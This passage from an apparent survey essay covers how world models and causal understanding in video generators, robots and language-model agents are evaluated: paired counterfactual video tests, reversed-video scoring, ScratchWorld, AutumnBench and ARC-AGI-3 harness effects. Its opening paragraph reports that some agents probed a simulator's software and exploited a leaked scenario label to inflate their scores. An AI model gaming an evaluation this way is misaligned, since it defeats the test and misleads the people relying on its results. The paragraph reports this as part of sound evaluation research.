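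Memory could still help with the antenna. In a well-known wartime story, the statistician Abraham Wald advised against armouring bombers only where the returning planes had bullet holes. A model that remembers the story might leave the antenna alone without running any experiments. Some agents found an even easier shortcut by probing the simulator's software, where they discovered a label that revealed which scenario they were in. This raised their survival rate by an average of 18.5 percentage points before the researchers closed the leak.

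## Testing whether a video model's prediction changes with the cause

An agent can find out what lights a blicket detector by putting objects on it. A video generator can't experiment this way because it only predicts what comes next from a picture and some instructions. An evaluator can instead change one detail of the scene, or one action, and check whether the predicted future changes in the right way and otherwise stays the same.

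### One scene, one change, two futures

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van. The evaluator starts with a frame from just before the driver brakes, since a later frame would already show part of the result. The evaluator then writes two instructions that differ only in one detail, "brakes gently" or "brakes hard", and doesn't mention where the car stops. The model generates a video from each, and the evaluator scores three things separately:

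| What the two videos show | Change carried out | Rest kept fixed | Outcome right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes gently in both | No | Yes | No |
| It brakes harder in the second but stops in the same place | Yes | Yes | No |
| It brakes harder and stops sooner, but on a different street | Yes | No | Yes |
| It brakes harder and stops sooner, and nothing else differs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of these videos could look realistic by itself. In the first row, the model may just have ignored a word. The second row is better evidence that the model hasn't learned what braking does.

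Video generators also start from random noise, so two videos made from the same instruction will differ. To rule out noise as the cause of a difference, the evaluator can make several videos per instruction and check that the outcomes differ more between instructions than within them. The evaluator can also hold the noise fixed. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) gives two branches the same past and noise, so that only the actions differ, and copies the simulator's state at the fork to get the true alternative outcome. This is closer to a counterfactual than comparing two independently generated videos, which tests only the effect of an intervention. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that a counterfactual has to replay the same world with one decision changed.

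*OneWorld* (2026) also checks whether one set of physical facts could explain several futures from the same start. If a crate slides as if empty after one push and as if full after another, each video may be plausible on its own, but they can't both show the same crate.

### What-If World

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the paired design to 319 pairs of prompts, using real frames from driving videos and recordings of robot arms. The prompts never state the outcome, and the two in each pair differ in one of six things: surface friction, the material or medium, the obstacles, where an action is applied, how forcefully it is applied, or when its steps happen.

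Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos on four yes-or-no criteria. In the paired version, *adherence* means that the actions visibly differ as instructed. *Physics* means that the motion matches until the change and then separates plausibly. *Environment* means that the backgrounds match, and *outcome* means that the final states differ in the right direction. The overall score is the average of the four. These are the percentages of pairs that passed, with a last row, calculated from the scoring rules, for an imaginary model that produces the same stable video twice:

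| | Adherence | Physics | Environment | Outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 49 | 43 | 70 | 45 | 52 |
| Veo 3.1 | 48 | 40 | 71 | 45 | 51 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 42 | 29 | 65 | 32 | 42 |
| Kling 3.0 | 35 | 24 | 75 | 21 | 39 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 25 | 19 | 73 | 15 | 33 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 32 | 21 | 51 | 26 | 32 |
| Wan2.2 | 22 | 14 | 60 | 17 | 28 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 20 | 12 | 65 | 11 | 27 |
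| CogVideoX1.5 | 18 | 11 | 51 | 11 | 23 |
| Same video twice | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 25 |

No model scored above 52%. The four open-source models (Cosmos-Predict2, Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX) averaged about 28%, barely more than the imaginary model gets for ignoring every change. The outcome column is therefore a better guide to causal understanding than the average. The open-source models scored between 11% and 17% in that column.

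Models score higher when evaluators judge videos one at a time. HunyuanVideo passed the physics check on 64% of single videos but only 12% of pairs. In 90% of all paired physics failures, the two videos showed the same motion. In one example, a car brakes on a dry road and then on a frozen one, and the model draws the snow correctly but gives the car the same stopping distance. In another, a gripper closes in mid-air before it reaches a marker and still picks the marker up.

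The models got the outcome right most often when the prompts changed how hard an action was (40%) and least often when the prompts changed surface friction (14%). In one of the benchmark's narrower categories, the mass of an object, they were right 7% of the time. Cai and colleagues suggest that models do better when the changed variable is visible in the first frame. This doesn't explain the result for force, because the first frame doesn't show how hard a driver is about to accelerate. A better explanation may be that the consequences are easy to see, since hard acceleration changes the motion dramatically.

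Familiarity probably matters too. Grok Imagine got the outcome right in 83% of pairs when a car had to speed up behind another one, but in none when the car had to brake. Speeding up and braking both change the gap between the cars, so a model that understood how speed affects the gap should get both right.

### Playing videos backwards

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-source video generators without having them generate anything. It took 1,232 real videos of everyday events, physics experiments, people and animals, and reversed each one. A model that has learned how events unfold should assign a lower probability to a shattered vase reassembling itself than to a vase breaking.

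These generators learn by removing random noise from videos. The researchers added the same noise to the forward and reversed versions of each video and measured the model's error in estimating it, averaged over ten noise levels. A larger error indicates that the model assigns the video a lower probability. The *Reverse Surprise Index* (RSI) is the share of videos for which the reversed version gives the larger error, averaged over the four collections. Random guessing would give an RSI of 50%.

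A model could score well just by knowing which way things usually move. The researchers therefore had Gemini 3.0 Pro sort the videos by whether one event visibly causes another, as when a hammer breaks a vase, or not, as when a car cruises along a road. The *Causality Cognition Index* (CCI) is the RSI for the causal videos minus the RSI for the others. The idea comes from an infant experiment by Leslie and Keeble, and it assumes that reversing a causal video breaks two expectations, about time and about causes, while reversing a non-causal one breaks only the first. Here are some of the results, in percent, with the CCI in percentage points:

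| | RSI, all videos | RSI, causal | RSI, non-causal | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.2 | −0.2 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 5.9 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 45.5 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 5.4 |
| People | 79.1 | 85.1 | 76.4 | 8.7 |

LTX-Video-2B was the best model at telling forward videos from reversed ones, but it did no better on causal videos than on others. Wan2.1-14B had the highest CCI of any model, about two thirds of the human figure, but this overstates how close it is to people, because it identified the direction of only 55% of the causal videos, compared with 85% for people. The smaller Wan model had almost the same CCI, even though it assigned the reversed version a higher probability in over half of the videos of each kind. Xie and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the CCI without the RSI.

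HunyuanVideo's overall RSI of 52% looks like guessing, but the model scored 87% on human actions and only 26% on general everyday events. The general collection has 500 videos, so 26% is far too low to be chance. The model usually assigned a higher probability to the reversed version of those videos, which suggests that something other than causal knowledge strongly affects the measure.

Subtracting one RSI from another also doesn't fully isolate causes. A video of breaking glass may be easier to tell from its reverse than a video of a cruising car, even for a viewer that doesn't understand what broke the glass. The researchers found almost the same amount of motion in the two groups, but reversal could still be more obvious in one than in the other. They also say they are testing visible cause and effect, not interventions. Reversing a video changes the order of everything in it, so this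 test can't show whether a prediction would change if only the cause changed.

### Many actions from one saved state

For a robot, the most useful causes to change are its own actions. In *CST-WM*, Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that follows a moving person. The robot uses a world model, in the wider sense that includes transitions, to predict whether each possible action would keep the person in view.

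The training data contain a confounder, as in the lever and lamp example. The robot that recorded them turned towards the person, so the person's position affected both what the robot did and what it saw next. A predictor can learn that the person is usually in view after a left turn, but the robot turned left because the person was there.

The researchers saved 500 simulator states and ran the same 32 action sequences from each one, both in the simulator and in each model. Every sequence follows every state, so the choice of action no longer reveals where the person is. They scored each future by whether the person stayed visible at a suitable distance, then compared the model's ranking of the 32 sequences with the simulator's using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

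Their own model reached 0.68, compared with 0.47 for a larger model that lets the action affect every part of the prediction. CST-WM has a block that stops the current action from directly changing the model's internal record of the person. The action can affect that record only by moving the camera and changing the view. Removing just the block gives the most informative comparison:

| | With block | Without block |
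|---|---|---|
| Predicting visibility after 8 recorded actions (0.5 is guessing) | 0.675 | 0.701 |
| Ranking the 32 action sequences | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Finding the person again after losing them | 76% | 61% |

The model without the block was slightly better at predicting the outcomes of the recorded actions but clearly worse at judging actions the robot hadn't taken. An evaluator who tested only on recorded data would have picked the wrong model.

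Hu and colleagues also swapped the current action for others and measured how much the internal record of the person changed. The record hardly changed in their model, but the block guarantees this, so the result confirms that the block works without showing that the model learned anything about causes.

A larger response to a swapped action isn't necessarily better. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) notes that a prediction can respond to an action in the physically wrong direction. In the paper's simulated environment, many effects of an action never reached the observation, so a small response could also be correct. Comparing the model's rankings with a simulator's avoids both problems, but it tests only the robot's own actions and so requires no causal knowledge beyond a good transition function.

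### Instructions, correlations and judges

When a text prompt specifies the change, a model may fail because it did not follow the instructions. This is a serious problem for What-If World, where the action never happened in about half of the outcome failures. The models produced 2,871 pairs of videos. In 314 pairs, both videos passed every separate check, and only 8.3% of those pairs had the wrong outcome. So only about 26 of the 2,159 outcome failures came from pairs whose videos were otherwise faultless.

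Cai and colleagues added the expected outcome to Grok Imagine's prompts, which raised its outcome score only from 45% to 52%. The model evidently has trouble generating some outcomes even when the prompt describes them. The two scores cover slightly different sets of categories, so the gain is approximate.

The separate scores can still identify wrong outcomes that aren't caused by a failure to follow instructions. On road friction, Kling 3.0 passed the adherence check in 14 of 15 pairs and kept the background the same in all 15, but got the outcome right in only three. When a prompt for this kind of environmental change contradicted the starting picture, the researchers edited the picture, for example by adding snow, so the model didn't have to rely on the text alone.

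Xie and colleagues used the forward video's caption for both directions, so the reversed video could have looked wrong just because it didn't match the caption. When they repeated the test on three models with no caption, the RSI fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The robot model doesn't have this problem because it takes velocities as input.

Other benchmarks change the scene directly. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) creates 2,832 variants by deleting, moving or resizing one object or changing its mass, then reruns the simulation for each to get a reference outcome. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) varies the viewpoint, the surroundings, or the object's type or appearance. Some of these changes, such as a new colour, shouldn't affect the motion, so they test whether the predicted motion stays the same.

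Begiristain and colleagues count any of several physically valid futures as correct and compare the effect of each change with the variation between random seeds. The video models they tested were especially sensitive to changes of viewpoint and surroundings. However, their sensitivity score measures changes in video quality, so a model whose videos are equally bad in every condition would look consistent. In one of their three events, an object passes behind another, so a failure there may be the kind of tracking error that hidden-object tests look for. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions against comparing scores from CRONOS and What-If World, because the two make different kinds of changes.

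Even when a model's prediction changes correctly with the cause, the change may come from learned correlation. A model trained on many videos of cars braking hard and stopping quickly can reproduce both the braking and the stop without having learned that one causes the other. What-If World can't rule this out, although Grok Imagine's uneven results suggest that familiarity plays a large part. YoCausal is more vulnerable to this problem because almost no training video shows a vase reassembling itself.

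A better test uses cases where the usual outcome is wrong. *MiraBench* (2026) includes a robot's failed attempt to pick up a milk carton. Given the failing action, the video model Wan2.2 generated a clean, realistic and successful lift, probably because most attempts in its training data succeeded. Hu and colleagues answer the objection most directly, because their 32 sequences break the link between the robot's action and the person's position.

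Automated judges also make mistakes. On 421 samples, What-If World's judge agreed with people 82.3% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (84.0%). This supports the broad results but not small differences between models, and it doesn't show that the judge is equally accurate in every category. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* found that most models that interpret video are close to chance at telling whether a clip is running backwards, so scores that depend on the order of events may be less reliable.

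YoCausal uses its judge only to sort videos, and switching to a different judge changes the ranking of models somewhat. The robot study compares predictions with a simulator, but relies on an object detector to determine whether the person is visible.

*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's error by showing it the simulator's videos as well as the model's. In one scene, a rolling object has to hit another, topple it and set off a cascade. Google's Project Genie preserved the whole chain in 3 of 15 runs. On separate questions about individual causes, its videos scored only ten percentage points below the simulator's, so the model often got individual steps right without preserving the whole chain.

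## Scoring tracking and causal inference in the same environment

Suppose a model finds a hidden ball in 60% of trials on one benchmark and identifies the blickets in 90% of trials on another. The model may be worse at tracking than at causal inference, or the gap could come from differences in the benchmarks' length, wording or how often a guess succeeds. A fair comparison needs a single environment in which the evaluator can hide the object or withhold the rule without changing anything else.

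### Four versions of one task

In a simple version, a ball drops into one of four boxes, which then slide around the floor and stop. One of four coloured levers unlocks them. The agent pulls one lever, opens one box, and passes if it gets the ball. The boxes are either glass, which shows the ball, or wood, which hides it. Before each trial the agent practises with empty boxes. In half of the trials a sign names the right lever, and in the other half the agent has to discover it during practice.

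Here are some invented scores, in percent, with 100 trials in each cell:

| | Ball visible | Ball hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rule given | 95 | 60 |
| Rule to be inferred | 90 | 50 |

The 95% shows that the agent can steer, follow the sign and open boxes. Starting from there, hiding the ball costs 35 points and withholding the rule costs 5. Whether these costs are real depends on the margin of error for a difference between two cells. With n trials in each, the 95% margin is roughly

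1.96 × √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

For scores of 95% and 60%, the margin of error on the difference is 10.5 points, well below the 35-point gap, so hiding the ball clearly lowers the agent's score. For 95% and 90%, the margin is 7.3 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap. Having to infer the rule might therefore lower the score by 12 points or not at all. The evaluator would need a little over 200 trials per cell to reduce that margin to 5 points.

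The fourth cell tests whether the two difficulties make each other worse. Withholding the rule lowers the score by 5 points when the ball is visible and 10 when it is hidden, perhaps because the agent has to remember both the ball's place and the results of its experiments. But the difference between those drops depends on all four scores, so its margin of error is 15.5 points, and the data are consistent with a large interaction in either direction. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 1,000 trials per cell. An evaluator who can't run that many should report the effect of hiding the ball and make no claim about the interaction.

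The expected fourth score also depends on how "no interaction" is defined. If the drops in score add up, it should be 95 − 35 − 5 = 55%. If the agent needs two independent successes, the scores multiply, and it should be 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.95, or about 57%. The difference is small here but grows when both drops are large, so it's best to choose the definition before seeing the results.

Guessing makes hiding the ball appear to hurt tracking less than it does. If an agent guesses whenever it loses track of the ball, it will still open the right box in a quarter of those trials, so a score of 60% means that it kept track in only about half of all trials.

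The practice period should be the same length with or without a sign, so that the agent gets equal experience of the room in every version. The agent should also be able to see whether each practice box is open or shut. If it can't see what a lever did, it may fail to find the rule for the same reason that it loses the ball, and the evaluator would count a tracking failure as a causal one.

An agent that tries every lever itself learns only the effects of its own actions. To test whether it distinguishes watching from doing, the evaluator could first show it a recording of someone who pulls a useless lever whenever a timer is about to unlock the boxes. If the agent later finds that pulling the lever does nothing but still pulls it to open the boxes, it has mistaken a correlation in the recording for an effect of the lever.

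### A game in which almost nothing changes

Computer programs suit this design because an evaluator can show or withhold their rules and rerun them after any change. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses projects written in Scratch, a language in which people build games and animations by stacking blocks. A project has visible parts, such as the characters' positions, and hidden ones, such as variables and the messages that scripts send one another. The researchers fixed every source of chance, so the same start and the same key presses always lead to the same result. The answers to the benchmark's 892 items came from running the programs rather than from a human judge.

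One example is a fruit-catching game. Pressing the right arrow moves a basket 40 steps. When an apple touches the basket, the apple disappears, the score goes up by one, and the program sends the message "caught". A penguin changes costume when it receives the message. When the score reaches 10, the backdrop changes and the apples fall faster.

Suppose the score is 7, the basket is at position 208, and somebody presses the right arrow. The basket would move to 248, but the edge of the stage stops it at 240, where it touches an apple. The score becomes 8 and the penguin changes costume. In all, six of the game state's 496 fields change.

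A model that copies the old state without predicting anything gets 490 of the 496 fields right, or 98.8%. A model that has learned "the arrow adds 40" and moves the basket to 248 also scores 98.8%, although it has learned a little more than the first.

Lin and Zhang therefore give credit only for changes. The score is an F₁, which combines precision (the share of predicted changes that are correct) with recall (the share of real changes that the model found):

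F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If naming the right field is enough, the model that answers 248 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/6, which gives an F₁ of 28.6%. If the new value must also be right, that model scores zero. The copier scores zero under both rules. Lin and Zhang use the stricter rule for the main score.

Copying also scores well elsewhere in the benchmark. The copier got 91.4% of all fields right on computer-generated projects that ran for several steps, but no credit on one-step items in which something changed. Those figures come from different sets of items, so they aren't directly comparable, but the fruit game shows the same problem within a single item. Repeating the same video earned a quarter of the marks on What-If World for a similar reason.

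### With and without the program

Lin and Zhang tested seven language models, all released by July 2026. For the main one-step test, each received a table of the current state and the action, without the program. Separate items covered actions that changed nothing, where the right answer is an empty list. In a different test, the models saw a record of what had happened and had to predict how it would have gone with one thing altered. These are the results for the three best models on the one-step test, in percent, with an imaginary model that always answers "no change":

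| | One step: changes (F₁) | One step: no change | Altered past: changes (F₁) | Altered past: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0 | 94 | 34.3 | 85.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.3 | 46 | 40.4 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0 | 80 | 33.7 | 81.1 |
| Always "no change" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The other four models scored 5% or less on one-step changes. All seven scored zero on projects by real users, although Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally named a field that did change.

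With the program added to the prompt, every model improved by between 22 and 52 points, to scores between 41.9% and 55.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from third place to first. Reading a program and inferring one are evidently different skills, so a ranking of "world models" means little without a description of what information the models had.

The version with the program corresponds to the "rule given" row of the two-by-two design. It shows that missing rules don't explain all of the best model's 70-point shortfall, since even with the rules in the prompt, the best score was nearly 45 points short of perfect. The models still left out real changes and invented others. The hidden object and the undiscovered cause don't explain this remaining shortfall, because in this version no object was hidden and the models were given the rules.

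The version without the program is a poor match for the "rule to be inferred" row. The agent in the room with the levers can experiment, but a model in the one-step test gets one state and one action, and has little else to go on besides the names of the characters and variables. Nobody could work out from a single state that an arrow key moves the basket 40 steps rather than 10, or that a penguin responds to apples. A score of 30% therefore measures how well a model guesses a program from its labels, and is hardly evidence about whether the model could find the rule by experimenting.

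The sample is also very small, as only 17 of the one-step items in the computer-generated set involve a change. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 33 changed fields, of which Opus 5 got nine right and GPT-5.6 Sol three. When Lin and Zhang gave the models general tools such as a command line, but not the program, Opus 5 rose to 36.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 10.5%. By the same arithmetic, that is three more correct fields for Opus 5 and one fewer for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer reasoning also had uneven effects, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring highest, at 20%, on its second-highest setting.

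The large effects, such as every model's gain from seeing the program, are more trustworthy. However, the researchers didn't test the tools together with the visible program. With both, a model might get everything right just by running the program. There is also no human score for comparison.

### Naming a cause and changing one

In one of ScratchWorld's two tests of causal understanding, a model must say whether a given event will happen and, if so, reconstruct the chain of rules behind it. For the penguin's costume change, the key press moves the basket, the basket collides with the apple, the apple vanishes, the score changes, a message is sent, and the script that receives it changes the costume. The tempting answer, "The arrow changes the costume", is wrong because a press doesn't affect the penguin when the basket is farther left, and an apple that falls into a stationary basket changes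 the costume without a press.

Half of the 840 answers were about cases with a real event, but the models predicted an event only 12 times and were right ten times. Their accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 52.5%, while always answering "no event" would score 50%. No model reconstructed a complete chain.

Lin and Zhang conclude that causal grounding is absent, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The chain has to match the program's own trace exactly, so a model with six of seven links right scores the same as one with none. Most of the experiments also withheld the program. If this one did too, a model could have worked out that catching apples changes the penguin but could not have named the message that connects them. Failing to predict the event is stronger evidence, since predicting it doesn't require knowing the program's internal names. But that failure may also reflect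 a lack of evidence about the rules, and a model that doesn't know the rules may reasonably predict that nothing will happen.

The altered-past test avoids the naming problem. It replays an episode with one change, such as a basket that starts at 100 instead of 208, and the model has to predict the result. In this example, the basket moves to 140, touches nothing, and the score stays at 7. Because the program's random elements are held fixed, this is a true counterfactual, and the right answer is known exactly.

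The outcome didn't change in 127 of the 160 items, so a model that always answered "no change" would be right 79% of the time. Scoring items with and without a change separately reveals this bias. Kimi K3 was the best at predicting real changes and by far the worst of the three models in the table at recognising when nothing would change. DeepSeek V4 Flash recognised every item without a change but scored 19.7% on the others. Across the seven models, those that did better on one kind of item tended to do worse on the other. These differences may reflect how readily each model predicts change, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish that readiness from causal knowledge.

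All four of these models predicted more changes correctly in the altered past than in the one-step test. They had a record of the episode to learn from, which would explain the higher scores, although the two tests also used different items.

### Why hidden state seemed to decay faster

Lin and Zhang tested tracking by giving the models a starting state and 2 to 20 actions and asking them to predict the final state. In the fruit game, a model that fails to count one catch has the wrong score from then on. It will then predict that the apples speed up later than they do, and its predictions after that may also be wrong.

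Between 2 and 20 actions, average accuracy fell by 6.9 points over all fields and by 14.2 points over hidden fields. At 20 actions, the models still got 88% to 95% of all fields and 76% to 88% of hidden fields right. The researchers take the faster decline on hidden fields as a sign that errors concentrate in hidden state.

That may be correct, but these scores have the copying problem again, since they count every field and not only the changed ones. A copier's accuracy would also decline over a longer run as more fields changed, and faster for fields that change more often. If hidden fields such as scores and timers change more often than visible ones such as characters' costumes, accuracy on hidden fields would decline faster even for a model that tracks nothing. The copier's 91.4% on a similar set of items is close to what the models achieved after 20 actions. Plotting the copier's decline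 beside the models', separately for visible and hidden fields, would show whether copying could explain the models' results.

"Hidden" also has an unusual meaning here, referring to fields that don't appear in a picture of the game. But the models in this test received no picture or table after the start, so they could see neither the basket's position nor the score. To measure the effect of hiding a field, an evaluator would have to run the same items twice, once with a fresh view of the field after every action and once without.

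### Exploring first and answering later

Models tested on ScratchWorld never get to press a key and see what happens. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces *WorldTest*, a protocol that lets agents experiment in this way. An agent first explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. The evaluator then gives the agent a task in a modified version of the environment and scores only what it does there. The paper uses "world model" to cover transitions as well as states. Because the scoring relies on behaviour alone, people and very different kinds of AI can take the same test.

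*AutumnBench* applies the protocol to 43 small worlds on a grid, most of them 16 cells wide. Some resemble Atari games, and others imitate growing plants or the building of sandcastles. In one, the player moves a grey probe around while a blue bar gives a rough reading of its distance to the nearest treasure. Clicking on the right cell reveals the treasure. Each world comes with three tasks, for a total of 129:

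| Task | What the agent does | What it needs to know | What needs no knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked frames | Watches a partly covered sequence and picks the covered part of the last frame from six options | The rules, and what has happened under the mask | Guessing gives 17% |
| Change detection | Acts in a world where one rule changes partway through, and marks the moment | What the original rules allow | A very late answer still scores about 0.2 out of 1 |
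| Planning | Brings part of the grid into a given pattern, without resets | What its own actions do over many steps | Random actions reach the goal 40% of the time, given 1,000 steps |

The masked frames come closest to testing tracking, because even an agent that knows the rules perfectly can lose track of what moves under the mask. Planning tests whether the agent knows how its own actions change the world, and it may require little memory if the agent can see the whole grid. In nine of the 43 worlds, random actions always reached the goal within 1,000 steps, so success there is weak evidence of what the agent knows unless the evaluator also counts its steps.

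Change detection only requires the agent to notice an event that the old rules don't allow. The task resembles a causal test because somebody changes a rule from outside, but the agent doesn't have to identify which rule changed or predict what the new one will do. The scoring is also lenient, since an agent that marks a moment twice as late as the correct one gets 0.71 under the published formula.

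None of the tasks isolates either ability, because the agent always has to discover the rules first. If it fails on a masked frame, it may have lost track of the covered objects, or it may never have learned how they move. AutumnBench has only the "rule to be inferred" row of the two-by-two design. The missing row would be easy to add, since every world is a short program that the evaluator could show to the agent. Warrier and colleagues built a solver with access to the programs to find the best scores a perfect predictor could reach, but it isn't one of the language models under test.

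The benchmark also has few tests of tracking hidden state that changes by itself, for example through a hidden timer. Only two of the 43 worlds include such changes, so an evaluator interested in cases like the candle that burns down behind a screen would need more of them.

### What people did with the reset button

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than the models in every world and on all three tasks. They also explored differently, using the reset in every world. Claude left it unused in 31 of the 43 worlds, Qwen in eight and o3 in three.

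A reset lets the player run a controlled experiment by repeating the same moves up to some point, doing one thing differently, and seeing what changes. In a world without chance, this directly answers a counterfactual question about the earlier attempt. People's moves after a reset closely resembled their moves before it, which suggests they used resets this way. On a measure of the longest shared sequence, where 1 is a perfect match, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36.

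Another published comparison is less convincing because it measures shares of distinct actions, with a click on each cell counted separately. By this measure, resets and deliberate waiting each made up 12.5% of people's actions, and together less than 7% of any model's. A model that clicks on 50 different cells will have a low share of resets no matter how often it resets.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that resets cause better learning. People who understand a world better may make better use of the reset button. A direct test would be to remove the button for some people, or to instruct a model to repeat its last attempt with one change.

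On masked frames, the models also sometimes detected that the sequence contradicted the rules they had initially inferred, but still answered using those rules. This failure to revise a causal belief produces the same wrong answer as losing track of an object.

### Who the human in the comparison is

Twenty people attempted each AutumnBench problem. Warrier and colleagues compared the models with a composite human baseline, made up of the 80th-percentile score on each problem. They used the 80th percentile to represent an engaged player, because many online participants make little effort.

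The choice makes a large difference on tasks that are simply right or wrong. If five of the 20 people solve a problem, the imaginary person gets full marks for it. On the masked frames, if all 20 people guessed at random, at least five would be right on about 23% of problems, whereas one person guessing would be right on 17%. More importantly, a problem that a third of people can solve will usually count as solved. The imaginary person's score can also combine different people's successes on different problems, so it may be higher than any real participant's.

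Each model, by contrast, had one attempt at each problem. Models also vary between attempts, so the fair comparison would use the 80th percentile of 20 attempts by the same model. The human lead was large enough that it may well have remained under that comparison, and it did remain after several changes to the wording of the prompts. But the result compares a strong composite of people with a single attempt by models that are now more than a year old.

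### Models that now solve games without instructions

More recent scores come from ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how the rules of one level carry over to the next. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a model that finds the rules by long trial and error still scores poorly.

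In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often identified what a control did, such as rotating an object, but not why that mattered. Winning a level did not always mean that a model understood the game. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions after wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character, a mistake that happened not to matter until the second level.

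By November the best models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. So any claim that language models can't discover the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it is out of date. The human lead on AutumnBench is probably out of date too, although its games are different.

These scores depend heavily on what the model is able to remember. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In an alternative setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software summarises a long history instead of losing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both, at different levels of reasoning effort:

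| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra effort made almost no difference when the model kept its reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that it scored 96.7% even with the effort set to none. But extra effort helped a great deal when the model kept only notes, perhaps because it had to work out parts of the game again on every turn.

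Newer models show the same gap. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that with notes only, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With reasoning kept, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. The models' order changes with the setup, so scores from a single setup are not enough to show that one model is better at discovering rules.

The gap was first disputed in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of its difficulty to the surrounding software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and eventually its oldest moves. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons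 fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. The setup that preserves a model's memory is the better test of whether it can find a rule, while the standard setup is more informative about how well it copes when it has to choose what to write down.

In the two-by-two design, this comparison varies memory, while the model always has to infer the rule. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points lower when it lost its reasoning. The invented agent's score fell by about as much when the ball was hidden, but GPT-6 Astra could see the games' objects as well as before and had lost a record of its own conclusions. An evaluator who saw only the 62.7% score might have attributed the missing points to weak causal inference.

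ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had developed for tracking state and planning moves. Whether such explicit models make an agent succeed is a separate question, which Rodionov (2026) studies in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* by building four versions of one coding agent. The first keeps its account of the game in text. The second writes the account as a program it can run, the third also simplifies the program at intervals, and the fourth must also make the program reproduce every past observation exactly. Each version adds to the one before, so a difference in scores between consecutive versions points to the part that was added.

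ARC-AGI-3 has no version in which the model receives the rules. An evaluator could add one by putting a written description of each game in the prompt, and could then hide an object partway through a level to get all four cells. But with scores near 100%, the current games leave little room to measure how much withholding the rules lowers performance. The evaluator would need harder games, and probably less predictable ones. ARC Prize notes that every game so far has deterministic rules and a fixed goal, so a model can trust the result of a single experiment. It never has to work out whether a lever failed by chance, or whether a hidden timer, rather than the model's action, caused a change.

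## Finding out why a system passed or failed

Comparing scores within one environment shows which change hurts a system, but not how the system does the task. An agent that nearly always finds a visible ball may be following a rule that happens to work in that room. If it often fails when a box hides the ball, it may have forgotten where the ball was, or it may have remembered and got stuck on the way. Psychologists who study animals have argued for decades about how to interpret such passes and failures, and AI evaluators can reuse much of their work.

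### The trap tube

The classic example is a test using a transparent horizontal tube with a hole halfway along and a closed cup, the trap, beneath the hole. A reward lies in the tube beside the hole, and the animal has a stick to push it with. The reward slides out if the animal pushes from the correct end and drops into the trap if it pushes from the other. In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli gave four capuchin monkeys 140 trials each, and three did no better than chance.

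An animal that succeeds may have worked out that the reward would fall into the trap, or it may have learned to put the stick in at the end farther from the reward, which always works when the trap is in the middle. To tell these explanations apart, researchers turned the tube over so that the trap pointed upwards and couldn't catch anything. Megan, a chimpanzee who had learned to avoid the trap, still used the far end on 39 of 40 trials. James Reaux and Daniel Povinelli, who tested her, concluded that she didn't understand how the trap worked.

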